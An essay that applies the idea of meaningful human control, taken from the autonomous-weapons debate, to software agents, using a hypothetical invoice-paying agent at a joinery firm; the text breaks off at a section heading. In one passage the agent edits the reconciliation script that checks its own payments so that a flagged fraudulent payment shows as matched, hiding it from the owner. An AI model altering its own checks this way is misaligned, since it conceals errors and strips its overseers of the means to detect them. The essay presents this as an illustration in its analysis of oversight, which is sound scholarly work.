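# Measuring Degrees of Meaningful Human Control over Software Agents

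## Why the presence of a person is not yet control

Meaningful human control means that an autonomous system responds to the reasons of the people it acts for, and that some person understands the system well enough to answer for what it does. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that select their own targets. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. It is now also relevant to software agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by using tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. In most of these settings a person is present, such as a driver behind the wheel or a clerk who clicks "approve". The word "meaningful" reflects the suspicion that someone can be present and still have very little control, and the hard part is to specify what else control requires.

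### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The paper criticised a government minister's promise to the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and added that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that the promise was too vague to settle the matter. Nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a human having set some of its mission parameters, so on a loose reading every weapon is under human control, including those the promise seemed to rule out.

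Article 36 therefore asked for control over each individual attack, and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 specified individual attacks because a commander who launches a system that goes on to make several attacks does not have meaningful control over the later ones if each calls for a fresh look at the target and its surroundings.

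By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme of United Nations talks, according to Horowitz and Scharre (2015) in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They worried that without a definition it would remain a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", but they thought some early definitions were far too strict. One group of experts wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people firing catapults never had such awareness, and that people throwing rocks never had a way to call off the attack. Their own, more modest definition requires that operators make informed and conscious decisions, that they know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and that the weapon has been tested and the operators trained to use it.

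Diplomats have still not settled the matter. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's expert group, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners would write "meaningful". It lists practical means, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a way to switch the weapon off in time. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still used the older phrase that week.

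### The responsibility gap

The worry behind the campaign was older than the phrase. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when machines keep learning while in use, their makers and operators can no longer predict what they will do, and so cannot fairly bear responsibility for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) defines a responsibility gap more generally, as a situation in which it is indeterminate whom one could justifiably hold responsible for what an autonomous system does, because the usual criteria of knowledge, control and causal connection no longer apply.

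Horowitz and Scharre cite a real failure in which humans had developed, tested and fielded a weapon, but the malfunctioning weapon selected the targets. In 2003, during the Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots.

The law could try to close any such gap by naming somebody responsible. The GGE on LAWS draft takes this approach, holding that states and individuals stay responsible at all times because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds instead that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is already meaningful human control. On questions of blame, the campaigners seem to have the stronger argument. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, legal responsibility for a machine's failure is not absolute, but depends on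 what a person could foresee and what precautions they took. Declaring somebody responsible does not make the harm foreseeable to them, though the same work does not conclude that regulators are helpless.

### What the word "meaningful" adds

Much later work builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They took "meaningful human control" to capture three ideas, each of which rules out an easy but inadequate way of claiming control.

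The easiest claim to make is that a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person has some place in the process between the machine's proposal and its effect. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person literally fires the weapon but controls almost nothing, because the light gives no information about the target or the consequences. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish two things that can go wrong. The person may lack the information or the options to steer the process, or may be fully able to influence one part of it but unable to reach the part that matters more morally.

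A person can still have control when there are machines in the chain. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether to fire. The pilot could see the same screen and have a reason not to fire, whereas the person with the light bulb has nothing on which to base such a decision.

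Even a person who deliberately affects an outcome may not have meaningful control over it, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The person may lack the psychological capacity to respond well under the circumstances, as when a supervisor has one second to react, or may not understand what the system can and cannot do, as when a supervisor has read only the brochure. Some of the remedy lies in work done before the operator takes over, because even an attentive operator has little information about how an untested system will behave. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats testing in realistic and variable conditions, and adequately predictable behaviour, as essential to making human control meaningful.

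Some kinds of legal liability need only a simple causal link, so a firm may have to pay for damage it could not have prevented. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if there is political will to hold somebody responsible but these conditions are not met, the result may be unfair to the person blamed and hard to enforce in court. A person placed in the loop mainly to take the blame would be the clearest example.

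They propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands it and accepts responsibility for its effects. They also insist that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control.

### From weapons to software

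None of the three ideas mentions weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were already considering cars, and cite the driver who died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode misidentified a white truck as part of the sky. In their briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) also began with technology in general. They suggested that control over any technology improves if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if its user has accurate information about the aim, the device and the context, if a human can act in time, and if somebody is accountable. "In time" might mean within picoseconds or days.

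*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and content moderation among the concept's civilian applications. The paper attributes the need for such control to features that AI systems share across these fields: they learn, they are opaque, they affect people who never chose to use them, and they act with little supervision. One of its examples is a hiring tool that scores recorded video interviews for traits such as creativity. The employer sets the pass mark and so influences every rejection, but gets no explanation of how the tool arrives at a score.

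Two worries from the debate over autonomous weapons also apply to software agents: that the machine will make mistakes, and that it will be unclear who answers for them. Many critics of these weapons also hold that it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who lives and dies, however well it does so, but hardly anyone would make that objection to a machine that pays a bill. The concept of meaningful human control was vague in the weapons debate and remains so. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, judge that it still works more as a philosophy of control than as a theory one can act on.

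### Software agents, tool calls and permissions

A software agent consists of a language model and a program around it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that program as a "wrapper" which connects the model to outside services, called tools. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it produces a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in the inputs. A call to a payment tool, for example, might give a payee, an account number and an amount. The wrapper then carries out the call or blocks it. The model's output has no effect in the world until the wrapper acts on it, so the wrapper is the natural place for a safeguard.

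An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A permission is a rule that lets the agent take a kind of action, on stated objects and within stated limits, such as paying known suppliers up to a fixed sum. Permissions fairly closely resemble the draft weapons rules, which limit target, area, duration and number. Some permissions require an approval request, in which the wrapper holds back a tool call, shows it to a person, and waits for a yes or a no.

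By 2026, agents were so common in programming that open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes to the code, had begun to write rules for them. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares six such policies. Only two, those of the compiler project LLVM and the charting library matplotlib, deal with an agent that acts on its own. The other four make "the contributor" responsible and do not cover cases with no human contributor. When an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, the project rejected it under an existing prohibition. The algebra library SymPy had no rule that fitted the case. It never adopted an amendment proposed in February 2026, and the issue was still open in May.

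### An unread invoice

In a hypothetical case, a joinery firm with nine employees uses an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads the firm's email, pays invoices from the firm's bank account, and maintains a short reconciliation script that matches every outgoing payment to an invoice. The owner, who is the principal, lets the agent read mail and edit the script freely, but it must ask her before each payment.

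A fraudster sends the firm an invoice for £4,180 under its timber supplier's letterhead, with new bank details. The agent prepares the payment, and an approval request appears on the owner's phone, showing the supplier's name, the amount and two buttons. She is on a building site. She recognises the name and the amount seems plausible for timber, so she presses "approve" without opening the invoice.

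A human was in the loop, she took a positive action, and the log has her name and the time. Of the things Article 36 asked for, only information is missing, but its absence undermines the rest. The agent did the damage when it accepted a new account number while reading the mail, and the request she approved did not show the change. She would have pressed the same button if the invoice had been genuine, a duplicate, or a bill for timber that never came, so her click did not depend on anything that made the payment right or wrong.

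Unlike the person with the light bulb, who had nothing to open, she could have opened the invoice. That difference may justify some blame for carelessness, but it does not show that she controlled the payment. She had a veto but never judged whether to use it, and a veto gives her even less control if thirty such requests arrive in a day. If she had opened the invoice, she would have seen the line about new bank details, but she would still have had to ring the supplier to find out whether they were genuine.

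The script makes things worse. That night it flags a payment to an unknown account. The agent's job is to keep the script working, so the agent adds the new account number to the supplier's entry, and the month's report shows every payment as matched. Even an owner who read the report carefully would not learn that a payment had been flagged, because the agent maintains the check on its own work.

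It is hard to say who is responsible for the £4,180. The bank can point to her approval, and the company that sells the agent never saw the invoice. The firm may well bear the loss, and that could be reasonable as a rule about who pays, but it would be unfair to say that she chose to pay a fraudster. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* calls this kind of case a "proxy gap", in which an agent stands in for its user with just enough autonomy to weaken the user's knowledge and control.

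A better permission would have let the agent pay any account the firm had paid before, up to a limit, but required it to stop at a new account number and show her the old one beside it. She would have clicked far less often and probably controlled more, so the number of human clicks is a poor measure of control. But a permission is a rule written in advance about payees, sums and files. She wants the firm to pay what it owes, to the people it owes, when it can afford to, and it is not obvious that any list of such rules amounts to that. How much control does she have over the agent, and can permissions express it?

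## What it means for a system to respond to human reasons

How much control the joinery firm's owner has over her agent depends first on tracking, which is whether the agent's behaviour would change with the relevant reasons and facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built this condition from two philosophical theories about people, one of when they are responsible for their actions and the other of what it takes for them to know something.

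### Guidance control

The theory of responsibility comes from a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They are compatibilists, who think a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it. This view suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven because, if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza look instead at the process that produces an action, which they call the "mechanism". A person has guidance control of an action when the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

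Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain "moderately" with the example of someone buying a $50 concert ticket. The buyer must be receptive to reasons, so if the ticket had cost $5 million, they would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. The pattern of reasons they would recognise must also make sense. Someone who could see that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was too much would not qualify. The buyer must also be reactive, meaning able to choose on the basis of a recognised reason. This requirement is much weaker. It is met if there is one possible situation in which the buyer sees a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

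Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an agoraphobic to illustrate a lack of guidance control. He sees somebody in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk, and he accepts that he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors. He is receptive to the reason for helping but cannot react to it.

Fischer and Ravizza, who developed the theory, are less strict. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years, misses his daughter's wedding, and would go out only if the house were on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) considered Fred responsible for staying in because his fear is strong but not irresistible, although they would not blame him. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) admitted that the case was difficult and was open to a more demanding test of reactivity. For software, the more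 demanding test seems clearly right. An agent that would hold back a payment only if it exceeded the bank balance reacts to one reason, but its owner would hardly call that control.

Todd and Tognazzini identified a different problem. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not yours. His mechanism passes the general test, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible, because he could not recognise the one reason that mattered. One repair they consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the reason actually present, as well as reasons in general.

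Software can easily have Tony's problem. The invoice agent might stop duplicates, wrong totals and bills for timber that never arrived, but not react to a changed account number. It would then respond to most of the owner's reasons and still send £4,180 to a fraudster. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for responsiveness to the reasons "relevant in the circumstances", which fits the repair better than the original theory.

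The other half of guidance control is ownership. People must have taken responsibility for the way they decide, so someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. Ownership became the tracing condition, and responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition.

### Two conditionals from the theory of knowledge

Philosophers usually explain responsiveness by what a person would do in other possible situations. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* says that, roughly, a responsive person would refrain from the action in a range of scenarios that contain a sufficient reason to refrain. To make this more exact, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Robert Nozick, who had also used claims about other possible situations to define knowledge.

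In their example, you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal, and you go to make coffee. When you come back, you see Federer serving at match point, so you switch off, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

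Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, which reprints part of a book from 1981, adds two requirements to true belief. For any statement p:

- If p were not true, the person would not believe p.
- If p were true, the person would believe p.

When both conditions hold, the belief "tracks" the truth. The Wimbledon viewer fails the first condition. Nozick uses a story from Gilbert Harman to show why the second is needed even when p is true and the person already believes it. A dictator is killed, and the newspapers report it, but then every newspaper falsely denies it. One man happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have dropped the belief if he had picked up a later edition, so he does not know that the dictator is dead.

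These are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different. Nozick reads them as covering only "close" situations, those that might easily have arisen. A belief can therefore track the truth even if some far-fetched deception would have fooled the believer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the people who use it. For example, a military system that reports whether children are present at a target must report them if and only if they are there. Its behaviour must also change when its users' moral reasons change. The system must do this "demonstrably and verifiably", which means that someone must be able to show that it does.

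For the invoice agent, assuming that the bill is due and the money is there, the conditionals are:

- If the invoice were disputed, the agent would not pay it.
- If the invoice were not disputed, the agent would pay it.

The owner needs both, because an agent that never paid anyone would satisfy the first, and one that paid every bill would satisfy the second.

Each conditional relies on two links. Suppose half the timber never arrived and the owner has emailed the supplier to complain. The agent must first track the facts by connecting that email with the invoice. It must then withhold the money because the owner does not want to pay for timber she has not received. An agent that misses the email fails at the first link. An agent that marks the invoice as disputed but pays it anyway because the due date has come fails at the second, much like the agoraphobic.

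Her reasons can also change while the facts about the invoice stay the same. If she decides to reserve cash for wages until a customer pays, the agent should hold even an undisputed invoice. The pair of conditionals above therefore covers only one of many reasons, and each of the other relevant reasons needs its own pair.

Whether a system tracks can depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. It tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error and can correct for it, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. Similarly, the owner may know that "paid" in the agent's report means only "scheduled for Friday", while a new bookkeeper may not.

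### Right answers from the wrong feature

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures without a mistake, but it was responding to snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the animals, it would have to tell wolves from huskies across a wide variety of backgrounds.

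An invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it handles several hundred genuine invoices and a dozen fraudulent ones in its first year, and all the fraudulent ones are badly made, with a blurred logo or columns that do not line up. The agent pays every genuine invoice and stops every fraud, but only because it stops anything with odd formatting. The owner sees a perfect record, even though both conditionals are already false. Then a fraudster copies the layout of a real invoice from the timber supplier exactly and changes the bank details, and the agent pays. The next month the supplier switches to new accounting software that changes how its invoices look, and the agent stops paying them even though they are genuine.

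Odd formatting has some value as evidence, and a careful clerk would notice it too. But the clerk would also respond to the new account number when the formatting was perfect. Distinguishing the clerk from the agent requires cases where one feature appears without the other, which is the idea behind experiments that vary the reasons one at a time.

On one view, such cases matter only if they could easily have arisen. Nozick discusses a man who sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. The man does not know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a copy. Copies in another country would not matter. By this standard, the agent might have tracked fraud well enough while nobody could forge the supplier's layout, but stopped doing so once somebody could, even if its code had not changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for right answers in "a great variety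 of possible worlds", which sounds stricter. The stricter reading seems safer for payments, since fraudsters look for situations that nobody has tested.

Changing the conditions a system operates under can also improve tracking without improving the system itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, limiting an agent's permissions so that it must stop at any new account number can improve tracking, even though the agent gets no better at spotting forged invoices.

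### Reliability, prediction and causal control

The invoice agent's perfect first year shows why a good track record is not the same as tracking. A record covers only the cases that came up, while the conditionals also cover cases that might have. Tracking is still a kind of reliability, because a system that tracks is reliable across changes in the features that matter. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick's 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations* classes his theory as a variety of reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable mechanism.

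Predicting what the user wants is also different from responding to her reasons. Suppose the firm replaced the approval request with a model that predicts which button the owner would press. It would correctly predict that she would approve the fraudulent invoice, and so would reproduce her mistake along with her wishes. Her wishes are also not the only reasons that matter. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger who does not mind ignoring a stop sign that drivers often overlook. The car should consider traffic law and road etiquette as well as the passenger's habits and preferences.

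A person can also cause an outcome that doesn't depend on the right things. Nozick imagines someone floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His being in the tank helps to cause the belief, but the psychologists could just as well have given him the opposite belief, so he does not know where he is. Similarly, the owner's click caused the payment, but she would have clicked the same way for a genuine invoice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail to track human reasons to actions done under the influence of a phobia or a strong drug. The person's mind causes these actions but does not rationally control them.

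Engineers often work with a looser idea of control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, discuss John Michon's 1985 model of driving, which separates planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the car. They take the model to imply that a person is in control to the extent that the car responds to them at any of these levels. A passenger who picks only the destination would then have some control, and so would an owner who tells her agent to "keep the suppliers paid" and never checks on it again. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that this treats people as in control even when they hold "very loose reins". Michon's model also allows software to be the controller, although only a human can be held responsible.

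### Control against the operator's wishes, and for bad ends

The tracking condition allows a system to disobey its operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system that does so can still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. If the joinery owner told her agent to pay a supplier under government sanctions and it refused, the payment system could still be under human control, though not hers alone.

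They also accept that a system under control may do wrong. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack. The weapon acts in line with her reasons, so it meets the tracking condition, and she is plainly culpable. This seems right, because otherwise she could excuse herself by saying that the weapon was out of control. A less dramatic case would be an owner whose agent always pays the smallest suppliers late because they cannot afford to sue.

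Saying that such a weapon tracks "moral" reasons is a little odd, but Kozlovski observes that this literature uses the term as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. This makes the condition flexible, but also heavily dependent on which reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that deciding this is itself a moral judgement, so two people could accept the condition and disagree about whether a given system meets it.

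The fraudulent payment shows that the condition is useful to the owner only if it specifies whose reasons count. The agent responded to the fraudster's reasons, because it would have sent the money to a different account if he had typed a different number. If any person's reasons count, he had control of the firm's payments, as he more or less did on that occasion.

### From one mind to a chain of people and machines

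Fischer and Ravizza wrote about the mechanism inside a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory by appealing to the "extended mind", the view that human thinking takes place partly in tools and surroundings outside the head. They argue that if people make and carry out decisions through artefacts, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism by which its users act, and that the whole mechanism should then meet the conditions for guidance control.

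The argument probably does not need the premise that an invoice agent is part of anybody's mind, which many readers will doubt. Wherever the owner's mind ends, her control over a payment depends on the whole route from her reasons to the bank transfer. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people, devices, infrastructure and legal rules as parts of the system, and want every part to respond to reasons. In the case of the £4,180, the owner on the building site was one of the parts that failed to respond.

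A more serious difficulty is that an ordinary person has the reasons, makes the decision and takes the blame, while a chain divides these among several parties. In the firm, the owner has the reasons, a software company built much of the mechanism, and the bookkeeper may get the blame. Good tracking does not settle which of them is responsible, so the theory needs its separate tracing condition far more for a chain than for one person.

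The extension also changes what it means to respond to a reason. In the original theory, a person has to recognise a reason as a reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a machine's behaviour vary with the reasons people have, not that the machine have any general capacity for moral understanding. This weaker requirement looks sensible for judging control, since the owner does not need an agent that understands fairness, as long as it stops paying when fairness gives her a reason to stop. But when a person understands a reason, we can expect that understanding to extend to cases nobody has foreseen. Behaviour that merely varies in the right way gives less assurance of that, as the husky classifier showed.

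The conditionals also assume that the owner's reasons settle what the agent should do, but Kozlovski argues that they often do not. Suppose the firm has enough cash this week to pay only one of two invoices, one from the merchant who has waited longest and the other from a sole trader who needs the money most. Neither choice may be better, and the two may not be exactly equal. Tracking the owner's reasons then cannot determine which invoice to pay. The agent could still respond to the reasons that do exist, for example by not paying a third firm first, but the owner may well want to choose between these two invoices herself.

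### Systems that behave probabilistically

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so an agent might decline to pay a disputed invoice 97 times in 100 and pay it the other three. Is it then true that the agent would not pay if the invoice were disputed?

The puzzle affects everyday statements too. In *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*, Moss considers someone holding a china plate. If she dropped it, there is a minute chance that a gust of hot air would cushion its fall, so the plate might survive. This makes it unclear what to say about the ordinary claim that the plate would break if she dropped it. A theory of control that allowed no chance of failure would rule out human clerks as well as software agents.

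Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a probabilistic system can still track human reasons, but it has to respond to the world in a satisfactory way. They say that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a particular purpose. They do not propose a figure, but they say a robot in healthcare should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop.

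Sherrilyn Roush's reworking of Nozick offers a way to write such a threshold down. In *Tracking Truth*, she replaces the two conditionals with conditional probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.95. Adapted to the invoice agent, with s as the threshold, the requirements become:

- P(agent does not pay | invoice is disputed) > s
- P(agent pays | invoice is not disputed) > s

The two probabilities should be measured separately because disputes are rare. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a year, of which 20 are disputed. An agent that paid all of them would make the right decision 98% of the time, but its first probability would be zero. An agent that scored 0.95 on both would pay about one disputed invoice a year and delay about 49 undisputed ones. If the owner can tolerate 49 delays but not one wrong payment, she should set a higher threshold for the first requirement than for the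 second.

So the reply answers the complaint that the conditionals make no sense for probabilistic systems, but it doesn't specify which invoices the probabilities should cover. The agent that responded to formatting would score 1 on both requirements if measured over the first year's invoices. An average can also hide the kind of blindness Tony had. One agent might miss 5% of disputed invoices at random, while another misses 5% because it never reacts to changed bank details. Their scores would be the same, but a fraudster who discovered the second agent's weakness could exploit it every time.

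## Whose reasons count, and how reasons differ from instructions

Before testing whether an agent tracks reasons, someone has to decide which reasons it should respond to. Its principal's instructions are obvious candidates because they are written down and anyone can check whether the agent followed them, but they express only part of what the principal wants. An agent can follow them and still defeat the principal's other aims.

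### Obeying without tracking, and tracking without obeying

Suppose that after the fraud the joinery firm's owner lets the agent pay familiar accounts without asking, up to £5,000 per invoice. She also tells it to pay undisputed invoices on the day they fall due. On the last Thursday of the month, the agent pays four such invoices, totalling £11,300. The account held £26,000 that morning and wages of £19,000 go out on Friday, so the firm is now £4,300 short. Any of the four suppliers would have waited until Monday, when a customer's money was due to arrive. The agent obeyed every instruction, but the owner had never told it that wages come first, because that seemed too obvious to mention.

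The next month she messages the agent from a building site, telling it to pay the ironmonger's £2,350 invoice at once because he has been chasing her. An hour earlier the ironmonger had emailed to say he had charged for the same hinges twice and would send a corrected invoice. The agent holds the payment and tells her why. It has disobeyed a clear instruction, but she gave it to pay what she owed, and she does not owe the full £2,350.

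*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) compares this kind of refusal to a guide dog's refusal to cross the road on command when crossing is unsafe. A guide dog may also pull its handler away from an obstacle, which the paper treats as a higher level of autonomy because the dog briefly takes over. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to work out what the ironmonger is owed and pay him that. Holding the payment is much easier to justify, because the owner can read the explanation and repeat her order if she disagrees. However, a refusal does not prove tracking, because an agent that has misread an instruction can appear to disobey in the same way.

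Most instructions leave gaps of this sort. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines harmless but incomplete instructions to agents that look after software systems, which leave the agent to decide whether to act, on what, and how far. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with requirements that a user would expect but never state. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean current projects or files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have since replaced those tested. But leading models were by then approaching full marks on many tests that state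 every criterion for success, so following instructions and inferring what they omit seem to be somewhat separate abilities.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sorted the reasons behind an action by borrowing a long-held view from the philosophy of action, that one action can have many correct explanations. For example, a driver turning right can intend to steer right, leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day, all at once.

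Their proximity scale orders such reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A proximal reason is close to a single action, like the intention to brake now. A distal reason is broader or earlier, such as a plan, a role's duties or a value, and applies to many actions. Only a reason's position relative to other reasons matters. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. A person can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones, like a bus passenger who wants to get home and has no view about any particular turn. Many of the most distal reasons, such as those behind traffic law, belong to people who are not in the vehicle.

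Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to cars that switch between manual and automatic driving, including the one in the fatal crash of 2016. The driver controlled that car in the limited sense that it was ready to obey every driving command. It would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, and would have returned the steering to him if he had touched the wheel. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not respond to that plan. It failed to detect the lorry. It also could not detect that he was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. They conclude that better automation could have given him more control. In the wages case, too, each payment matched an instruction, but together the payments defeated a plan.

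They suggest two rules that a system could follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass the first rule, respond to the most proximal.

In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through fog. Her car lets her until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves because her intention to drive straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In another, John sees the same wreck and tries to drive past without helping. His car takes over and pulls over to the side of the road, because a legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars like John's, and that other rules could favour individual freedom over safety.

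The two rules would have protected the wages in the invoice agent's case, but they would also justify refusing many other requests. Suppose the owner wants to pay a friend's invoice three weeks early as a favour. This conflicts with her general policy of holding on to cash, which is more distal, so under the rules the agent should refuse. But people often make exceptions to their own policies, and an exception can be a better guide to what they care about than the policy. The scale helps show how distal a reason is, but somebody still has to decide which reason should take priority.

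### Good reasons and the reasons that move people

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argued that work on the tracking condition had confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on one influential view is a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. She could also know that it will rain but fail to see that this is a reason to take an umbrella. Both kinds of reason occur all along the proximity scale, since people can be wrong about a single turn or about a career.

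Veluwenkamp thinks that tracking must concern normative reasons because the condition comes from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which try to explain why a person who is hypnotized or addicted lacks control. An addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants it and believes it will make her feel better, but she cannot act on the good reasons to stop. If control over one's own actions means being able to respond to good reasons, then a theory of control over machines that relies on the same idea should define control in the same way.

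The owner's approval of the fraudulent invoice supports this argument. Her motivating reason was her belief that she owed the money, but she had no normative reason to send anything to that account.

Kozlovski objects that a system that responds only to good reasons may interfere too much. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The plan is terrible, but should the car refuse to drive? Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed one remedy, which is to set explicit moral boundaries on what a system considers. A car could then assess whether a road is safe and leave the choice of destination to its passenger.

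Alida's two mistakes suggest where an invoice agent might draw the line between stopping a payment and only warning about it. When she ordered the agent to pay the ironmonger, she was missing a fact, and she would presumably be glad that it stopped. If she decides to sponsor a football team that the firm can barely afford, she may know all the facts and simply care more about the team than the agent's other guidance would suggest. In that case the agent should probably warn her and then pay. The line is not sharp, and the law or other people's rights may sometimes override it, but it would let an agent respond to good reasons without overruling its owner's informed choices.

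Veluwenkamp also noticed that normative reasons create a problem about responsibility. If you visit your mother because she is your mother, your reason is agent-relative, meaning that it is tied to you. If you visit her because the visit will produce happiness, your reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce the same happiness has it too. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are of the second kind. The argument then runs as follows:

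1. An account of meaningful human control should show who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in showing this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part, because no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer.

So anyone who accepts the first two claims has to reject utilitarianism and similar theories, which is a lot for a design standard to require. In the joinery firm, the fact that an account belongs to a fraudster gives the owner, the bookkeeper and the bank the same reason not to pay it. Even if an agent responds perfectly to that fact, we still would not know which of the three should answer for its mistakes.

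One way out is to insist that some reasons are agent-relative. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but this loses the support of the theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the second claim and use only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible. This option seems to give up the least, since tracking could still be used to judge whether the agent behaves as it should.

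### When reasons do not settle the choice

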